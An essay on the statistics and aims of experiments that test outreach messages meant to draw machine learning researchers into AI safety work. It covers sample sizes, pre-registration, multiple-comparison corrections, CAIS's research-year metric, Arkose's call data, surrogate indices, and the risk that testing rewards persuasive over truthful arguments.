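Adjustment barely reduces the required sample size when an action is rare, because even the people most likely to act usually don't. In the reading group example, concerned researchers are five times as likely as the others to join without a message, but concern explains only 1.5% of the variation in who joins. Adjusting for it would reduce the number of people needed per arm for message B from 2,010 to about 1,980.

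The earlier answer is more useful for deciding whom to include. Message B raised take-up among concerned researchers from 5% to 9%, and detecting that difference takes about 635 of them per arm. If 40% of researchers are concerned, the experimenter would have to screen roughly 3,200 people, compared with the 4,020 she would need if she included everyone, and only about 1,270 would have to read a message. The result would apply only to researchers who were already concerned.

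### Randomizing a whole mailing list

An experimenter can count sign-ups without a survey. She could randomly assign every address on a mailing list to one of two emails with different texts but the same invitation. Suppose one recipient in ten reads the email, and 2% of readers join after the control text and 4% after the message. Among all recipients, the rates are 0.2% and 0.4%, and detecting the difference takes about 23,500 emails. That is almost the same as the 22,800 invitations needed for a survey, because people who never open the email add hardly any noise to a count of rare actions.

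This design also tests the message as field-builders would use it, on busy people who aren't paid to read it. It can't show what readers believed afterwards. The experimenter would also be emailing thousands of researchers who never agreed to take part, so the study needs approval from an ethics board and an easy way for people to opt out. The pool of conference authors is limited, and a clumsy mass email could make many of them less willing to open the next one.

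### Naming one primary outcome

Suppose that an experimenter records all nine actions in the first table and that the message affects none of them. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one statistically significant difference would be

1 − 0.95⁹ = 37%.

Real outcomes overlap, since people who attend a group have usually signed up first. This makes the chance of at least one false positive somewhat lower, but it is still far above 5%, and experimenters could easily present whichever action happened to differ as the main finding.

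Experimenters usually guard against choosing an outcome after seeing the results by publicly registering one primary outcome before collecting data. "Engagement with AI safety" is too vague, because the experimenter can decide later what it means. "Attending at least one meeting within 60 days, among everyone assigned to either text" leaves little room for reinterpretation. Counting everyone assigned matters because a dull or alarming text may drive away some readers before they reach the invitation.

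The experimenter can still report the other outcomes, with a correction for testing several. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests to limit the chance of even one false finding. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among the effects that the experimenter declares significant. Hackenburg and colleagues used this method when they compared their eight persuasion strategies with the control conversation.

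Here is an invented example with five actions. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the message had no effect.

| Action | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened a link | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Asked for more reading | 0.015 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Booked a call | 0.028 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Signed a letter | 0.045 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
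| Applied to a fellowship | 0.300 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Without correction, four of the five differences would count as significant. With the Bonferroni correction, only the difference in opened links would. With the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, three would. For this procedure, the experimenter sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last row whose p-value is within its threshold, and counts that row and every row above it as significant.

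Akbulut and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons across all the main tests in their nine experiments. They did not correct a later analysis of which manipulative tactics were associated with changes in belief, and they describe that analysis as exploratory. This is a fair way to treat an unplanned analysis, as long as readers can distinguish it from the main tests.

Correcting for multiple comparisons means a study needs more participants to have the same chance of detecting a real effect. If all five actions mattered equally and the experimenter used a Bonferroni correction, detecting a rise from 2% to 4% in any one of them would take about 1,690 researchers per arm instead of 1,140. At a 10% response rate, the experimenter would have to send about 11,000 more invitations across both arms.

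## Which outcomes matter for building the field?

An experimenter has to decide what the message is for in order to choose one primary outcome. People who want to build the field of AI safety research have at least four aims, and a message that advances one may not advance the others.

### Four aims

Many field-builders want more people doing safety research, so the outcomes that matter to them are whether someone starts a project and stays in the field. Concern matters only if it leads to those outcomes. Arkose argued that the field was short of people with both strong machine learning credentials and a deep understanding of existential risk. But it also said its own work could fail because a shortage of researchers might not be what holds AI safety back, since many of the best jobs and grants were already very competitive. In that case, extra applicants would mostly change who gets those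 jobs and grants.

Another aim is for the profession to take the risk seriously. Most machine learning researchers will never work on safety, but they review papers, hire colleagues and advise managers on whether to release a model. A doctoral student who wants to study how people could oversee advanced AI needs a supervisor who considers it a respectable topic. The average response is what matters for this aim, because a small rise in concern and premise agreement across tens of thousands of people might change what researchers can comfortably say at work, even if none of them switches topic. The experimenter would need a sample that resembles the whole profession, because people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may already be interested in it.

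Some people mainly want researchers to push for rules. Rules bind every company, including those whose researchers remain unconvinced, and a researcher can publicly support one in a few minutes without leaving her job. The outcomes that matter for this goal are support for a specific policy and public statements, such as signing *Pacing the Frontier*. A legislator may well care more about a thousand signatures than about a thousand people who feel slightly more worried, though the signatures produce no research.

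The last aim is for researchers to be better informed, whatever they conclude. The outcomes to measure are understanding and calibration. Understanding can be tested by, for example, asking readers to explain both an argument and the best objection to it. Readers are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Field-builders could be wrong about the size of the risk or about which research reduces it, and researchers who understand the arguments are well placed to find the mistake. If the arguments are sound, understanding them should raise concern anyway. By this standard, a message could succeed even if it lowered concern, for example by moving someone from a badly supported 90% estimate of the chance of catastrophe to 40%.

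People disagree about how far the first two aims depend on each other. When discussing the pilot study with readers, Gates described a debate about how much researchers need to think in terms of existential risk to make useful progress on alignment. If they hardly need to, a field-builder can recruit with an interesting technical problem and ignore how concerned researchers are. But recruitment also requires concern if people who don't see the larger danger tend to drift towards whatever is easiest to publish.

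### Quality-adjusted research years

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, published cost-effectiveness models that put the first aim into a single unit, the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is a year of full-time work by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning community, at the peak of her productivity. She does the work now, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them. Other work counts for more or less:

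| Component | What it adjusts for | Value in the CAIS models |
|---|---|---|
| Research labour | Time spent on research | 1 for a year of 2,000 hours |
| Scientist-equivalence | Type of job | Professor 10, scientist 1, engineer or PhD student 0.1 |
| Ability | Research ability compared with the field's average | 1 for everyone in the programmes for professionals |
| Relevance | How useful the topic is for safety | Adversarial robustness 1, hidden "trojan" behaviour in models 10 |
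| Productivity | Distance from the person's career peak | About 0.5 midway through a PhD |
| Time discount | Preference for earlier research | 20% a year |
| Staying | Chance of still working in AI | Falls over a career |

For each participant,

QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫ (labour × relevance × productivity × discount × chance of staying) dt,

where the integral adds up 60 years from the start of the programme. The programme's benefit is the total with the programme minus the total without it.

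CAIS applied this to a social event on machine learning safety at NeurIPS, which cost about $5,200. The estimate develops in four steps:

| Step | Benefit in QARYs |
|---|---|
| About 300 people attend, and each one's research becomes 0.01 more relevant for 60 years | 180 |
| Weight the attendees by type of job | 400 |
| Replace 0.01 with CAIS's estimate of the change in relevance, roughly 0.05 | 2,100 |
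| Allow for productivity, people leaving AI and the 20% discount | 150 |

By this estimate, the social would produce about 29,000 QARYs per million dollars. Paying an exceptionally able scientist to work on trojans for a year would produce about 170 per million, so the social appears to be about 170 times as cost-effective. CAIS presented the models as a starting point for discussion and noted that socials are hard to scale up.

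The comparison depends heavily on the 0.05 change in attendees' average relevance. One reader checked the code and found that this was an increase from 0.206 to 0.257, or about 25%, which seemed to them a lot for a social. CAIS had estimated such changes by asking practitioners what they believed about participants' research, then adjusting the answers for consistency. It acknowledged that this method was not robust and recommended comparing participants' research records with those of a control population.

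Readers questioned other inputs too. One asked where the job weights came from, since a professor's year counts as much as a hundred student years. The discount rate is also contentious. At 20% a year, six research years done eight years from now are worth about one done today. CAIS's reason is that the first people in a young field do the most to shape it. Someone who thinks the best safety work will require more advanced AI systems might instead value research 20% more for each year of delay. They would then value less than a quarter of a research year done eight years from now as much as a full year done today. That person might prefer to send messages to undergraduates, while someone who accepts CAIS's rate would send them to professors.

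The largest disagreements are about relevance. CAIS estimates that switching between two plausible views of which topics matter could change a programme's estimated impact more than a thousandfold. The unit also excludes work by politicians and lobbyists, so people can't use it to choose between recruiting researchers and building pressure for regulation.

An experimenter testing messages could still use the components to decide what to record about each person who changes direction: their job, their new topic and how long they stay with it. With a control arm, the experimenter could also measure the change in relevance, which CAIS had to guess.

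### When a few people account for most of the benefit

An average change of 0.05 could mean that everyone at the social adjusted their research very slightly. It could also mean that one or two of the 300 attendees switched from a topic with a relevance of 0 to one with a relevance of 10. The total benefit would be about the same in both cases if those who switched had typical jobs, but an experimenter would see very different results.

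The next table compares two invented essays, each sent to 1,000 researchers. Each switcher is a research scientist who moves from an irrelevant topic to adversarial robustness and works on it for three years. With the 20% discount, a switcher of average ability contributes 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 2.44 QARYs.

| Result | Broad essay | Narrow essay |
|---|---|---|
| Change in concern (1 to 7) | Everyone rises by 0.45 points | Ten people rise by 3 points |
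| Average change | +0.30 SD | +0.02 SD |
| Additional people who switch | 2, of average ability | 4, one of them with an ability of 5 |
| Benefit | 4.9 QARYs | 19.5 QARYs |

The narrow essay produces four times as much research as the broad one, but its average effect on concern is one-fifteenth as large. The broad essay is better for someone who wants the whole profession to take the risk seriously.

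A trial with 800 authors would probably detect the broad essay's effect on concern and no effect from the narrow one, but it would be far too small to detect the difference in switching. An experimenter disappointed by the average result may then be tempted to claim that the message reached a few exceptional people. To test that claim, she has to specify in advance who counts as exceptional, perhaps by publication record, and what they would have to do. Otherwise she may decide afterwards that whoever switched was unusually able.

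### What Arkose's figures leave open

Arkose's approach suited the search for a few able people. *Arkose is closing* describes calls that averaged 37 minutes and introduced the risks, research directions close to the person's own work, and jobs or funding. Only 4% of the 311 professionals had more than one call. After their calls, 114 of the 311 set goals, and Arkose checked on their progress. In another funding appeal, Arkose estimated that 46% of the people it found by emailing conference authors had no prior knowledge of AI safety.

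The finding that 78% of respondents felt the call had accelerated their involvement excludes people who skipped the form. Depending on how they would have answered, the share among all participants could be anywhere from 41% to 89%. In an earlier Arkose update covering 86 respondents, about 62% expected to become involved up to 3 months sooner, 14% expected to become involved 3 to 12 months sooner, and three people (3.5%) reported a significant change of trajectory. The form asked how much they thought the call *would* change their involvement, so these answers are forecasts, made just after a half-hour conversation with someone who hoped the call would increase their involvement.

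Even if the answers are accurate, they combine very different benefits. If the 53 people in the first group gained an average of 1.5 months and the 12 in the second gained 7.5, their combined gain is about 14 years of earlier involvement. If the three who changed trajectory each did five years of safety research that they would not otherwise have done, they alone would add 15 years. Yet the headline figure of 78% would hardly change without them. "Involvement" could also mean reading papers rather than writing them.

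Arkose used a second form, six months after the call, to ask what people had done. After 223 calls, it reported 12 responses. Five people had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done new research that they said they would not otherwise have done. Those three are 25% of respondents, but with so few responses, the share doing such research among similar people could be anywhere from about 5% to 57%. People with something to report may also have been more likely to answer.

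At Arkose's budget of roughly $1,000 per call, one additional person doing research would cost $4,000 if the 25% held for everyone called, and about $74,000 if those three were the only ones among the 223. The $74,000 figure may be too high, because some of the 223 had not yet reached the six-month mark. Still, the two figures differ by a factor of nearly 20, enough that a funder could reasonably respond to them differently.

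Arkose could have narrowed this range with a waiting list. It could have randomly offered half the people who booked a call an immediate appointment and the other half an appointment six months later, then asked everyone about their research just before the second group's calls. With about 118 people in each group, it would have had a good chance of detecting a rise from 15% to 30% in the share who had started a safety project. Some people would have lost interest while waiting, and Arkose would have had to keep track of them too.

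Arkose closed because it ran out of money. Several funders had said it was close to meeting their bar, but it got little feedback on its applications and often none. The closure therefore isn't evidence about whether the calls worked.

### Predicting careers from early behaviour

Six months is a short time in a research career. Field-builders want to know who will still be doing safety research years later, but they usually have to choose between messages long before then. They could use a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that stands in for a later one, as when doctors use tumour size to predict survival.

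Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into a single prediction. They need two sets of data. The experiment shows who received the message and what they did soon afterwards. Older records, from people outside the experiment, show what people did early on and what became of them. The method then has three steps:

1. In the older records, estimate how the later outcome depends on early behaviour and on background, such as career stage. The predicted later outcome for a person is her surrogate index.
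2. Calculate the index for everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the control arm's average index from the message arm's.

In symbols, the index is E[Y | S, X], the expected later outcome Y for someone with early outcomes S and background X. With one early outcome and a straight-line relationship, the calculation reduces to

long-term effect = γ × (S₁ − S₀),

where S₁ and S₀ are the average early outcomes in the message and control arms, and γ is the difference in the later outcome that goes with a one-unit difference in the early one.

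Suppose that a field-builder's records cover researchers who did and didn't attend a reading group. Three years later, 20% of the attendees were publishing safety research, compared with 2% of the others, so γ is 0.18. In the earlier reading group example, the message about open problems raised attendance from 26 to 42 per 1,000. The predicted effect is

0.18 × (0.042 − 0.026) = 0.0029,

or about three additional safety researchers per 1,000 people.

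Apart from random assignment, this prediction relies on two assumptions. *Surrogacy* requires that, among people with the same attendance and background, which text they read is unrelated to their later research. *Comparability* requires that people with the same attendance and background have the same research prospects in the older records as in the experiment. Records from a time when fellowships were scarce might not meet the comparability requirement.

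Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training programme for welfare recipients in California. They used data from three other places to estimate how early employment relates to later employment, then applied that estimate to the early results of a randomized trial in Riverside. The programme raised average employment in Riverside by 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The index predicted 6.1 points from the first six quarters of data. Assuming that the average effect over those quarters would continue would have given 11.7 points. With one quarter of data the index predicted only 1.1 points, so it needed about a year and a half of records to come close. Those records also included employment, the outcome being predicted, whereas attending a reading group is a different activity from doing research.

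### People who come because of the message

The reading group prediction fails if people drawn in by the message are less likely to persist than people who came unprompted. Suppose that only 5% of the 16 extra attendees go on to do safety research:

| Attendees per 1,000 people | Number | Share who later do safety research | Later researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control arm | 26 | 20% | 5.2 |
| Message arm, would have come anyway | 26 | 20% | 5.2 |
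| Message arm, came because of the message | 16 | 5% | 0.8 |

Without the message, those 16 people would each have had a 2% chance of doing safety research. The true gain is therefore 16 × (0.05 − 0.02), or about half a researcher, and the index overstates it sixfold. Attendance has failed as a surrogate, because 14% of attendees in the message arm persist, compared with 20% in the control arm.

The likely reason is motivation. Researchers who find a reading group by themselves may already be planning to work on safety, so some of the 18-point gap in the older records may have nothing to do with the group. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that when a hidden trait like this affects both early and later outcomes, surrogate estimates are too high. Online companies have the same problem, since people who use a service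 heavily this week also tend to stay for months, partly because they have more free time. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26 specialists who run experiments for online platforms or study them broadly agreed that one should expect this bias.

A message can even raise the surrogate while lowering the outcome that the surrogate is supposed to predict, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Suppose the message also irritates some of the 958 people who don't attend, and the average chance that someone in this group ever does safety research falls from 2.0% to 1.9%. The field would then lose almost one researcher, more than the half a researcher that the message gained. Attendance figures wouldn't show this loss. Arkose mentioned the risk that poor outreach could make senior researchers less interested in AI safety.

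Measuring several early outcomes helps because a single one can mislead. Athey and colleagues describe a company that learns from informative advertisements that clicks predict purchases, then applies this to clickbait, which gets clicks from people with no interest in the product. Also measuring the time people spend on the website would reduce the error. Free dinner at a reading group can similarly attract people with little interest in the topic, so the experimenter could also measure whether people return for a fourth meeting or try one of the open problems. Comparing how many attendees from each arm are still coming after three months would give an early warning if the message's recruits are less committed.

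The specialists in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop preferred surrogates learned from past experiments over ones learned from records of what people chose to do. Learning surrogates from experiments requires at least as many long experiments as the index has early measurements, and field-builders may not have even one. The specialists were less worried about the surrogate paradox, since most thought that effects on their platforms rarely changed sign over time. In 200 tests at Netflix, a decision made after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But two months is short compared with a research career, and the specialists also said that simple surrogates can perform poorly when the outcome is a rare, one-off event. Taking up safety research is usually such an event. They concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment.

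### Does testing messages favour persuasion over truth?

Even if a field-builder solved all these measurement problems and found the essay that recruits the most researchers who stay in the field, the essay's argument could still be bad. One reader of the pilot study was alarmed by a discussion of how to make researchers more receptive, and worried that people would choose arguments because they are convincing rather than because they are true. The reader called such techniques "symmetric", meaning that they work as well for a false conclusion as for a true one.

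An experiment can favour misleading messages without anyone lying. An experimenter who tests twenty essays and keeps the one with the largest effect is selecting for whatever moves readers, which may include exaggeration. Fact-checking doesn't fully prevent this, because an essay can mislead by leaving out relevant facts. About half of the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. In the University College London survey, 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. Both statements are true, but a trial that scores essays by how much they raise concern would probably favour an essay that cites only the first, while a sceptic's trial would probably favour one that cites only the second.

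The reader who had suggested starting with uncontroversial material replied that this didn't involve saying anything untrue. He said he would be happy for sceptics to use the same approach on him, and expected the most truthful arguments to win if everyone did. That seems right for a long debate in which both sides get a hearing, but it is less reassuring when a busy researcher reads one email from one side.

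A better defence of testing is that true arguments often fail for bad reasons, such as jargon or poor timing, and that writers who don't run experiments still use intuition to choose what to emphasise. This defence works well when a trial compares two presentations of the same claims, but less well when one essay makes a stronger claim, because the stronger claim then also improves that essay's results.

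Measuring persistence also offers some protection against favoring exaggerated messages. Someone who spends years in the field will meet the objections to the argument that recruited her, and may leave if it was exaggerated. But she may also stay because she likes her colleagues or has built a career there, so persistence is only a weak test of that argument.

Experimenters can test more directly whether a message persuades through good reasons. Before the trial, a sceptic and a supporter could check each essay, and the experimenters could drop any that either considers misleading. The experimenters could also write a second version of an essay with a serious flaw in its reasoning. If the sound version raises concern by 0.30 SD and the flawed one by 0.25 SD, readers are mostly responding to something other than the quality of the argument. If the flawed version raises it by only 0.05 SD,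 most of the effect depends on the reasoning. Experimenters should tell participants who read the flawed essay about the flaw afterwards. The music text in the AI Impacts poll was an extreme version of this test, although the poll surveyed members of the public, and researchers may be better at spotting a gap in an argument about their own field.

The experimenter could measure understanding by asking readers to write down the best objection to the essay and having sceptics grade the answers without knowing who read what. A one-sided essay might raise readers' concern without making them any better than the control arm at stating the best objection.

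Forecasts can measure calibration and accuracy together. Participants give probabilities for events that will be settled within a year, such as whether an AI system will reach a certain score on a benchmark. The Brier score for each forecast is (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Suppose four of ten events happen. A researcher who said 40% for all of them scores an average of 0.24. If an essay about rapid progress had raised all her answers to 70%, her score would have worsened to 0.33. If seven of the ten events had happened, the same change would have improved her score from 0.30 to 0.21.

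These forecasts test what a researcher expects from AI over the next year. They provide much less evidence about whether people could lose control of far more capable systems, and nobody can score a forecast of extinction.
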